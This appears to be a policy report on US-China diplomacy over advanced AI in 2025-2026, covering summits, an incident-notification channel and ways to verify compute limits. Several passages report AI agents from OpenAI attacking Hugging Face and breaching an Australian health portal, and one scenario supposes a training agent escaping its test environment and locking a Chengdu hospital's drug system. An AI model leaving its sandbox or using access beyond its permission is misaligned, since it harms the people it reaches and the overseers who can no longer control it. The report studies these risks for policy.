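Even when a government notices that the gap is narrowing, it may try to widen it again. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, the United States restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. DeepSeek was not the only reason for the restriction, but the first US response was to defend its lead. The government agreed to allow sales again that summer.

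Parity would therefore probably change minds slowly, if Chinese laboratories matched the best American models several times and new controls failed to reopen the gap. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American attempt to secure the lead could push China into that race.

### When the weaker side asks for limits

A large gap could also lead one country to propose restraint. Suppose Chinese intelligence concludes that an American laboratory is six months from building a superintelligence that could locate China's missile submarines. China cannot catch up in time, so Beijing proposes that both countries stop training larger models and offers to admit inspectors.

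Beijing might well mean it, since its other options would include theft, sabotage and war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which trailing countries regularly entered direct military conflict. Rendall and colleagues warn that weaker states losing ground might also be tempted to automate nuclear decisions, which would put the 2024 pledge at risk.

Whether the United States held back would depend partly on how dangerous it thought its own project was. Katzke and Futerman imagine that it sees a 10% chance of losing control of the superintelligence it is about to build. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government concerned only with survival would go ahead. But if inspections reduced the Chinese risk below 10%, stopping would be safer. If China was so far behind that the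 risk was already below 10%, stopping would be safer even without an agreement. In practice, American leaders would also consider what they could gain by finishing first.

The Soviet Union made a similar demand in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Its delegate to the United Nations, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing ones within three months. A few days earlier, the United States had proposed giving up its bombs only after international control and inspection were in place. The two governments never agreed on the order. The Soviet Union was already secretly working on a bomb, which it tested in August 1949.

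American officials could reasonably suspect that Beijing wanted a pause so it could catch up. They would probably ask China to stop first and prove it, while Beijing would fear that the American project was continuing during the inspections. A Chinese threat of sabotage might give Washington a reason to bargain sooner, but it could also persuade the American laboratory to hide its work and finish faster.

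## Did the AI shocks of 2026 bring the two governments closer?

Between April and November 2026, AI alarmed governments several times, and Trump and Xi met three times. None of the events passed all five tests, so the earlier argument implies that there would be talks and perhaps incident notification, but no limits. That is roughly what happened. However, relations were also improving for other reasons, which could have led to the same steps without any scare.

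| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos and withholds it from the public |
| 13–15 May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| June | Washington restricts foreign access to Anthropic's newest models |
| July and August | Companies and investigators disclose attacks by AI agents |
| About 20 September | US and Chinese officials hold their first AI talks of Trump's second term |
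| 23–25 September | Xi visits Washington |
| 16 November | Washington tightens its controls on advanced chips |
| Mid-November | Outages disrupt American flights, banks and Microsoft services |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Although Mythos had not attacked anyone, it alarmed officials because people in government and industry thought it could break into government databases, banks and health systems. In the week of the Beijing summit, American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two governments had quietly discussed reviving an emergency channel for AI. The paper attributed the discussions to shared alarm over Mythos. One senior official said the White House wanted to use the summit to "open up a conversation" about a channel. Sullivan also said Washington's attitude had changed "in the past few weeks".

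The timing fits their account. The summit began five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and the administration had done little about AI talks in the previous year. But a state visit usually takes more than five weeks to arrange, so Mythos almost certainly put AI on the agenda but didn't prompt the meeting itself.

Most of these accounts come from Americans, so they are better evidence of alarm in Washington than in Beijing. China's leaders had seemed to want an emergency channel since 2023. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". That sounds more like fear of losing the race than fear of the technology. Chen (2026) reports in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Chinese companies had announced what they called Mythos-like products by early September.

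Mythos may therefore have been only partly a trigger event, changing minds mainly in Washington while giving Beijing a chance to get something it already wanted.

The change in Washington was also narrow. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, and that they saw AI as a winner-take-all race. If he was right, some people in the White House had changed their minds because of Mythos, but few outside it had.

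The summit produced little on AI beyond a promise to take the first step on the ladder. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, points out that nobody signed anything, and that by September China was still not receiving the chips Washington had licensed for sale. Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but the Asia Society found that Washington had still not issued a matching statement after the June order on Anthropic's models. China's Fudan University (2026) assessed the summit more favourably, concluding that it helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

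### The June order

The fear that made the White House want to talk also made it want to keep the technology from foreigners. In June the US government used export control law to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic's version of Mythos with added safeguards. Officials worried that foreign adversaries or non-state actors would trick the model into ignoring those safeguards. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, says the controls took Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks.

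The order was a form of unilateral restraint, since an American company lost sales and China gave up nothing in return. It did not stop Anthropic from building a better model. The Asia Society thinks it may have pushed foreign companies and governments to consider Chinese open models, which no American order can switch off. If it did, holding back alone put the United States at some disadvantage and gave China some benefit.

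Mythos led to both a proposal for talks and a new restriction within about two months. The two are compatible, since an official could want a phone line to Beijing in case a powerful model caused a crisis and still want to keep that model out of Chinese hands.

### What the rogue agents changed

The Center for American Progress believes that the shock of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents helped persuade leaders on both sides to talk, but the incidents cannot have caused the plan for talks, which came from the May summit. On 21 July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials were already planning the talks, only two days after OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

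The shocks may have influenced the agenda. According to Chen's sources, Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. In late August, around the time investigators published their findings on Hugging Face, China's internet regulator warned publicly about "extreme AI loss of control risks". The warning was more urgent in tone than what Chinese officials had said in Geneva, although Chinese policy documents had mentioned loss of control since 2024.

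But Beijing seems to have been worried mainly about American companies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. The Center for American Progress suspects that Communist Party leaders think the greatest danger is an American laboratory rushing out an uncontrollable model, and that they believe their own laboratories are under control. A government with that view has good reason to attend talks to learn what Washington is doing about the risk, but much less reason to limit its own companies. The incidents therefore fail the fourth test in Beijing.

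In a post from the same period, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, set two conditions for the talks. Washington had to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition and show that any rules would apply equally to American companies. The first condition is aimed partly at export controls, which Beijing regards as competition presented as security. The Center for American Progress thinks the second is easier to meet than it sounds, because American authorities were already restricting and investigating their own companies. It even argues that Washington was treating Chinese open models more leniently than American ones.

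Neither government was offering to slow down, and the two found common ground on regulating less. At a G20 meeting on innovation in early September, China signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed agreement that discourages new rules written specifically for AI.

A week later Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His remark could describe either game in the earlier worked example. If he would accept a pause that China joined, the United States is in an assurance game, and a credible Chinese offer could change his answer. If he would want to race anyway, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and China's expected refusal is only a convenient reason. His statement in November that American laboratories needed to hold their lead makes the second reading more likely. A Chinese offer of a verifiable pause would test this, but China does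 not appear to have made one.

### What the two countries agreed in Washington

Chen's sources expected the September talks to be devoted entirely to AI, and said China might send Ding Xuexiang, the senior official who coordinates its technology policy. Instead, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, his usual counterpart on trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Including AI in the trade consultations may have made the discussions easier to arrange, because the negotiators already knew one another and met often. It also makes it harder to tell whether the talks were a response to AI or a by-product of better trade relations.

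Trump met Xi at the White House on 24 September and wrote that day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", claiming that this was also China's position. Hours later, according to Roytburg, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always developed under human control. The two statements can be reconciled, but Xi did not publicly endorse Trump's.

Xi also told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Beijing wants to discuss cooperation on safety together with loosening the American chip controls, while Washington wants to keep the two issues separate.

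Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is China's list of what the summit achieved. AI is seventh of the eight items. The list provides for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet includes the same three points.

Apart from the name of the dialogue, the two governments differed over whether they had agreed on a new term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides would call AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, according to NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*. The disagreement is small, but it shows that the two governments could describe the same conversation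 differently even after settling nearly all of the wording.

Three days after the summit, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel. He also called the dialogue integral to a China–US relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Tying the talks to the wider relationship gives them a respectable place in Chinese policy, but it also makes them easier to suspend if that relationship deteriorates.

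The strongest result of the year still came in September. The two governments had held talks, the first step on the ladder, and had promised in nearly identical words to take the third, incident notification.

### Did the November round take place?

On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share practices for testing models and keeping humans in charge. He said they had agreed to establish the incident channel, which suggests it was not yet working.

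Neither government seems to have announced a separate November round of AI talks by early December. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have counted Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen as the round. By contrast, the Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that another military group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The lack of a similar report about AI suggests the round may have been delayed, but doesn't prove it.

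There is no public account of what either side disclosed, so it is unclear whether the two countries reached the fourth step (shared testing methods).

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump, Bessent and the Chinese government each gave a different account of what the two leaders agreed on AI in Shenzhen.

| Account | What it covers | Does it mention military decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent on CNBC, 20 November | No major military operation without human involvement | Yes |
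| Trump at the White House, 20 November | "Joint guardrails" that the two countries are going to create | No |
| Chinese report of the meeting, 19 November | Communication and coordination on AI safety risks, with AI always under human control | No |

Bessent described the understanding in two ways. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Suppose a general orders an attack on an air base and sends 200 drones, which choose their own targets once they arrive. This would satisfy the version about major actions, because a human launched the operation, but it might break the version about any military decisions, because the software made 200 more of them. Udinmwen notes that the governments still have to decide which actions count as major and how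 much human participation is enough.

Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but gave no details. He may have meant the understanding Bessent described, or something negotiators had not started to write. His statement was still a notable change from September, when he had wanted to leave AI as it was.

The Chinese wording, as reported by Global Times, covers all AI, so it is broader than Bessent's, but it commits Beijing to less. Xi had used almost the same phrase about human control in a July speech at the launch of China's new international AI organisation, and again in Washington in September. The repetition shows that the idea matters to him, but it is poor evidence that he accepted anything new in Shenzhen.

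VOA reported that no written statement from the talks is known to contain the military pledge. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also met during Trump's trip and issued a joint statement. The Korea Times lists nuclear risk reduction among its subjects, but not AI. Russia had previously opposed language on human control of nuclear weapons, so the pledge may not have suited a three-way statement. But Trump and Xi could have put it in a separate statement, as Biden and Xi effectively did in Lima.

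Each government announced a result on AI that the other did not publicly match, Beijing in May and Washington in November. Only the September agreement appears in both governments' texts. The November result, the Shenzhen understanding, falls short of the second step of the ladder, parallel statements, although Beijing could change that by publishing a matching sentence.

### The November outages

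In the week before the Shenzhen meeting, technical failures disrupted American air travel, banking and national security systems. A Microsoft outage affected hundreds of millions of users, and a nationwide halt to air travel disrupted more than 18,000 flights, according to The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026). Far more people noticed these failures than noticed the attack on Hugging Face.

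The top US intelligence official said on 18 November that the outages were separate, associated with maintenance and technical changes, and not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that companies had probably caused them by rushing to repair newly discovered flaws in their software. AI has made such flaws much easier to find, and hurried repairs can break the system.

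Both explanations can be true, because installing a repair is maintenance. They differ over how far back to trace the cause. An engineer might say that a bad update stopped the flights. Someone interested in AI policy might say that a model found 50 flaws in a month, so the airline's supplier tested each repair for a day instead of a week. In the second account, AI contributed to the outage even though it didn't misbehave and nobody misused it.

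The outages' link to AI was too indirect for them to work well as a trigger event. Both governments could see the disruption, but the American government did not publicly blame AI, so Beijing had no reason to. The United States could also address the problem without an agreement with China, for example by testing repairs more carefully or giving companies longer to install them.

The outages nonetheless had political effects in Washington. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called on the administration to brief Congress about them. The White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lost his job on 19 November. A person close to the White House said Trump fully supported firing him, while Axios reported that he left amicably after deciding not to serve another two years.

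The outages might also have influenced Trump's announcement of joint guardrails the next day, and KJZZ mentions them as background to it. But Trump gave the power of the technology as his reason, and he had just lost midterm elections in which voters of both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres. The outages, the elections, Xi and two years of warnings about AI could all have affected him, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

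The outages could also have damaged relations. If the intelligence official had said on the eve of the summit that he could not rule out a Chinese attack, Trump would have been under pressure to confront Xi, even if engineers later found a faulty update. The official's actual statement suited an administration that wanted a successful summit, but nothing public suggests it was wrong.

### Would better relations have been enough?

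The two governments also grew closer on matters unrelated to AI in 2026. They extended their trade truce by two months, arranged $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts, and worked together on drug cases. Their armed forces met more often. If a general improvement in relations led to all of this, it could have led to an AI dialogue as well.

Leaders also want something to announce at summits. Chen reports that Chinese officials repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks and saw them as a major deliverable of the Washington summit. An AI dialogue lets two leaders show progress without giving way on chips or Taiwan. CBS News says the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups that came out of it.

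Trump's relationship with Xi is another factor. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called diplomacy between the two leaders the anchor of US–China relations, and said that by late September they had met three times and spoken by telephone five times since Trump returned to office. The count appears in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Los Angeles Times supplement whose Chinese sponsor has every reason to present the relationship favourably. But the basic point is hard to dispute. A president who wants good meetings with Xi is more likely to accept a harmless item that Xi wants.

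Chinese state media and commentators instead said that Washington sought the AI talks because it feared China was winning. They pointed to the partnerships China made with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July (Asia Times, 2026). But the partnerships cannot explain the talks, because the two presidents had already agreed to the talks in May.

It helps to compare 2026 with earlier periods when relations were improving.

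| Period | AI scare | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside to Lima, 2023–24 | No single event | Talks, then the nuclear statement |
| Busan, autumn 2025 | No single event | A promise to cooperate, with no known measure |
| Beijing to Washington, May–September 2026 | Mythos, then the agents | Talks and an agreed incident channel |

The Busan meeting is the most useful comparison, because Trump and Xi led their countries then too. A friendlier relationship and a summit were not enough to start an AI dialogue in 2025, but they were after Mythos. However, the Beijing meeting was also a full state visit, and AI had become more capable and prominent in the intervening months even apart from Mythos.

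Biden and Xi held talks and agreed on a statement without a shock (first row), which weakens the case that shocks explain cooperation. But Biden's advisers already thought advanced AI could be dangerous, while Trump's initially had little interest in discussing it with China. Mythos may therefore have convinced Trump's White House of a danger that Biden's had already been persuaded to take seriously.

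Most plausibly, better relations gave Washington and Beijing regular opportunities to agree on something, and Mythos made Washington willing to use one of them for AI. This is the kind of policy window that Kingdon describes. The agent incidents came too late to start the dialogue but probably made incident notification seem more urgent. The evidence that Mythos had an effect is reasonably good, because officials described it at the time, but the evidence for the November events is little more than a coincidence in timing.

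None of the year's shocks visibly affected the race to build more capable AI. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, Washington issued the rule that limits how much advanced computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. Bessent said afterwards that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. He also said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. Bessent was leading the talks on AI risk while also defending measures to keep China behind.

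Better relations were also not always enough to complete an agreement. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but in early December they were still working on it. The Korea Times attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration. The AI dialogue involves even more parts of government, so it could easily stall in the same way.

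If relations cooled, it would be clearer why the two governments keep talking about AI. If the trade truce collapses when it expires in January but the AI talks continue, both governments probably see a danger they want to manage even when they are quarrelling. If the talks stop too, they were probably happening mainly because relations had improved.

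## What has to be in place before the event?

For a trigger event to produce bilateral restraint, the two governments would already need the wording of a limit, offices that can carry it out and a way to check each other's compliance. The Chernobyl accident shows how fast governments can agree when some of this work has been done beforehand.

### Chernobyl and the five-month convention

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. Moscow did not warn its neighbours. Two days later a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish officials traced the contamination to the Soviet Union and asked for an explanation. Moscow announced the accident that evening.

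On 26 September 1986, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force a month later. Negotiators had drafted the text in only about four weeks that summer, partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines in January 1985 on which nuclear events states should report and what they should tell other countries.

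The convention covers accidents at reactors and several other kinds of nuclear facility. A state must report an accident if it releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then pass on whatever would help them protect people, such as the likely cause, the amount released, the weather and monitoring results. Each member also keeps a contact point available at all hours.

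The treaty sets no numerical threshold for "significance", so the country that had the accident decides whether it counts. Countries don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. The treaty has no inspectors or penalties. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no government reported an accident. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so the release might not have been significant enough to require a report.

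Governments agreed on notification soon after the Chernobyl accident, but they didn't adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994, eight years after it. The same could easily happen after an AI disaster, with governments agreeing quickly on notification but arguing much longer about limits.

Sweden could measure the fallout from Chernobyl with its own instruments, which made the accident impossible to hide for long. A hospital whose computers have stopped working has no similar instrument to tell whether an AI agent was responsible, or whose agent it was. A channel for reporting AI incidents would therefore depend more on the honesty of the country at fault than one for nuclear accidents.

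### One incident, step by step

Suppose an American company is training an agent to repair software. On a Friday night the agent leaves its test environment, gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and, while looking for files, locks the system that dispenses drugs.

The company has to notice the intrusion before anyone can warn China. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack about six days after it ended. With a similar delay here, Chinese investigators would spend most of a week examining an intrusion into a Chinese hospital from an American address, with no explanation from the American side. Live monitoring of the agent would help the company notice sooner, while a communication channel with China is no help until it does.

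Next, the company has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Each country has part of such a system. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. That office has no role in diplomacy with China. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required many network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but the rules seem aimed mainly at organisations whose own networks are harmed, so a Chinese developer whose AI agent had damaged a hospital in Ohio might not think they applied.

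Officials in Washington then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. The September texts establishing the channel do not define "incident", and experts have suggested different thresholds. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, for example when an AI system knocks a hospital offline by mistake.

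| What an American agent does | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies files from a Chinese university and damages nothing | Report | Probably no report |
| Shuts down the Chengdu hospital | Report | Report |
| Enters a Chinese nuclear command network and damages nothing | Report | Unclear |
| Breaks into an American company | Report | Depends on the damage |
| Breaks into a government health portal in Australia | No report, if only the two countries' networks count | Probably no report |

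The last row is based on a real case in which, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached such a portal. An access threshold is easier to apply, because an engineer can usually tell that an agent entered a system before anyone knows what harm it did. But it would also produce many more reports, and would have obliged Washington to tell Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face, an American company. A harm threshold reserves the line for emergencies, but the warning may arrive after the damage has happened.

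Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Officials may not know which category applies when they call their counterparts. She and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warn that the two governments could have only minutes to decide, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

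Triolo says the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. If Washington calls, someone in Beijing has to understand a message such as "the agent may have left copies of its login details on two other servers" and know which engineer in Chengdu to tell. Jiang also wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents. That would suit an incident involving armed forces, but in this example Chinese officials might call the military line because they suspect an attack, while American officials call the civilian line to report an accident. The two governments would need a rule for linking the lines.

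Finally, both sides try to establish the cause. The best evidence is the company's record of what the agent did and why, which would be as sensitive as the Hugging Face transcripts. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that even test questions can be sensitive, because a test of how well a model carries out cyberattacks could also help train it to carry them out. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

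A first warning could be limited to a few facts agreed in advance, like the messages in Qi Haotian's proposed military channel. To help the hospital, Washington would have to send the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, the accounts it took over and the steps that stop it. It would not have to share the agent's reasoning or weights. Under the Chernobyl convention, states are likewise asked to share the facts that neighbours need to protect themselves, but not the design of the reactor. Beijing could still suspect that Washington was hiding an order to attack, but the hospital would be working again sooner.

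Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would carry warnings, write shared definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They base it on the maritime safety talks between the two militaries, which they regard as evidence that such meetings last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The unanswered calls after the 2001 collision near Hainan are a reason for caution, but the review meetings would give officials a reason to get to know one another before a crisis and a place to correct a bad first message.

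### Who would answer the call?

The Asia Society argues that bureaucracy may be a more immediate obstacle than distrust. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who can test advanced models are not the people with the power to make decisions. A working system would have to combine technical evaluation, national security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and access to the country's leader, and neither government has a single institution that does this.

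The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has most of the US government's experience in testing advanced AI models. Its agreements with AI companies are voluntary, and it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The National Security Agency has more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for talks with China. Bessent has the president's trust and leads the dialogue, but he runs it with a small staff from the Treasury Department, which has not usually dealt with AI.

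In China, the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the security services and the armed forces share responsibility for AI policy. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but cannot direct the others. CAISI's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research institutions. It does not test models, though some of its members do. If CAISI contacted the association about the Chengdu hospital, the experts on both sides might understand each other but have no authority to act.

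The United States also cannot easily agree with China on a shared threshold for dangerous hacking abilities if it keeps its own secret. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a process for deciding which models have such abilities, and encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days to test them before release. The benchmark that decides which models qualify is classified. This secrecy may be sensible, since a published threshold could reveal what American hackers can do.

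The Asia Society argues that without better offices, leaders who want to cooperate will produce "a channel rather than a process", though it does not claim that such offices would overcome distrust. Governments build offices quickly when they care about a problem, so the missing institutions may instead be a sign that neither leader cares enough. The Asia Society's argument explains slow follow-through better than outright refusal. Trump has promised joint guardrails. If he and Xi keep saying they want them and nothing appears on paper for a year, the Asia Society's explanation will look stronger.

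One suggested topic for early technical talks is the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which neither government wants to spread. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top secret setting since April 2024, so at least one US agency has relevant experience. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss because each country's spies use them against the other.

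### Four ways to prepare

The most cautious approach is for one government to plan alone. A RAND paper of May 2026, whose abstract appears in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), assumes that the United States benefits from keeping the option of engaging China later, and proposes five lines of effort to preserve that option. Such planning does not commit Washington to anything. Without telling Beijing, officials could, for instance, draft an incident message and decide which test results they would be willing to share and who would call whom. The weakness is that China might have no matching plan. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025), however, argues that cooperation on advanced AI will not emerge without a deliberate diplomatic effort.

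The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to define in advance what kind of "genuine security threat" from advanced AI would oblige them to take steps to slow development. The phrase comes from China's state broadcaster, which gives Beijing some ownership of it. The definition would start narrow and could be broadened later. The think tank also proposed an emergency line, a regular working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents on loss of control. It suggested that American officials begin the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese side.

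Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment prefers "parallel" discussion and action. As MacCarthy and Schonander explain his idea, each country would tell the other what it had found and was doing, and might promise to get in touch between meetings about anything urgent. Neither would adopt a test, safeguard or restraint only because the other had agreed to it. This avoids verification and bargaining, so it could start at once, for example with rules on monitoring hacking agents.

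Parallel action cannot solve an assurance game, though, because each side's decision has to depend on what the other does, and Sheehan's approach deliberately makes the two decisions independent.

Under a staged treaty, both countries might first declare their largest data centres, then admit inspectors, and only then accept a cap on training, so that each stage gives them some evidence before they take a bigger risk. Such plans can end in very strict limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. That is roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Clusters with more computing power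 than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in monitored facilities.

Neither government is close to accepting this. MacCarthy and Schonander think the next talks can't achieve even Triolo's more modest idea, a crisis mechanism with red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. They are probably right. But a draft takes very little effort to write, and one that looks unrealistic in a calm year could be the only one available after a disaster, as the IAEA's guidelines were in 1986.

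The approaches are also more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. Washington can plan alone while it exchanges test results with Beijing, and scientists can meanwhile work on the equipment that a later treaty would need.

### Can anyone check a limit yet?

Most proposals limit computing power, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. The time a training run takes is roughly:

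T = C / (N × S × U)

The total number of calculations in a training run is the number of chips, times the top speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, times the length of the run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and 40% is a reasonable value for the share achieved. A developer with 16 H100s would then need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. With 750, about the limit in Washington's November export rule, it would need about 39 days. If inspectors know where the chips are, they can therefore put an upper bound on what anyone could have trained.

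| Method | What it can check | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, electricity use and purchase records | Where large data centres are | In use now, but poor at finding small or disguised sites |
| Chip registers and location checks | Whether chips are where the owner says | Technically close, but politically difficult |
| Inspectors and network monitors | How many chips work together on one task | Possible with existing equipment, but rivals have not tried it |
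| Chip records of training | What a developer trained, and for how long | Research stage |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Available now, but unreliable |

A location check relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a trusted server within two milliseconds, it can be no more than 300 kilometres away. Nvidia has built software that can run a similar check. But in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected tracking features and back doors in its H20 chip, so Beijing would be unlikely to trust American location software. China also makes its own AI chips, which would need a register that Washington could trust.

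Inspectors could put monitors on the cables between groups of chips to help tell training from ordinary use, because training one large model usually moves far more data between chips than answering users' questions does. This distinction is becoming less reliable because developers have found ways to train with less communication between chips, and much of modern training consists of letting a model attempt tasks, which looks much like ordinary use.

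The most ambitious method would check the training itself. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and an inspector would rerun small pieces of it to check the results against the fingerprints. If the developer had faked 5% of the record, an inspector who reran 60 random pieces would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. This would raise the chance of detection, Coe and Vaynman's τ, without giving the inspector the finished model. Both countries would first need chips that neither could tamper with and a secure place to rerun the pieces. The method also cannot find undeclared chips.

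Even with perfect accounting of computing power, a fixed cap would become less restrictive as algorithms improved. By one well-known estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained at the cap two years after it took effect would perform as well as one trained with eight times as much computing power at the start. The two governments would have to keep lowering the cap or also limit research, which is far harder to inspect.

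A counting regime for large data centres could probably start within months if both leaders ordered it. Confirming that nobody was secretly training a dangerous model would take years of further work, which has to begin before a trigger event to be useful after one.

### The case against setting triggers in advance

The two governments could go beyond preparation and agree now that a particular event would automatically lead to restraint, but there are good reasons to be wary of such an agreement.

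The two governments would have to agree on what counts as the event. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has noted that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many ways. It also accepts that a government can always find a reason to reject a definition. Jiang has the same worry about "meaningful human control", a phrase both countries could use while allowing their machines very different amounts of freedom. A precise definition creates another problem, because if the pause begins only after an agent has caused 100 deaths, a government that wants to carry on can dispute the hundredth death or treat 99 as acceptable.

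An incident channel would also receive fewer warnings if every serious warning could trigger an automatic pause in a national AI programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government loses 1 point if its report leads only to an awkward phone call and 8 points if the report triggers a pause. If it hides the incident, it loses nothing unless it is caught, in which case it loses what it would have lost by reporting, plus 10. Reporting a incident that leads to a phone call is then the better choice whenever the chance of exposure is above 9%, but for one that triggers a pause, the chance has to be above 44%. American aviation regulators have long faced a similar problem, and they waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes.

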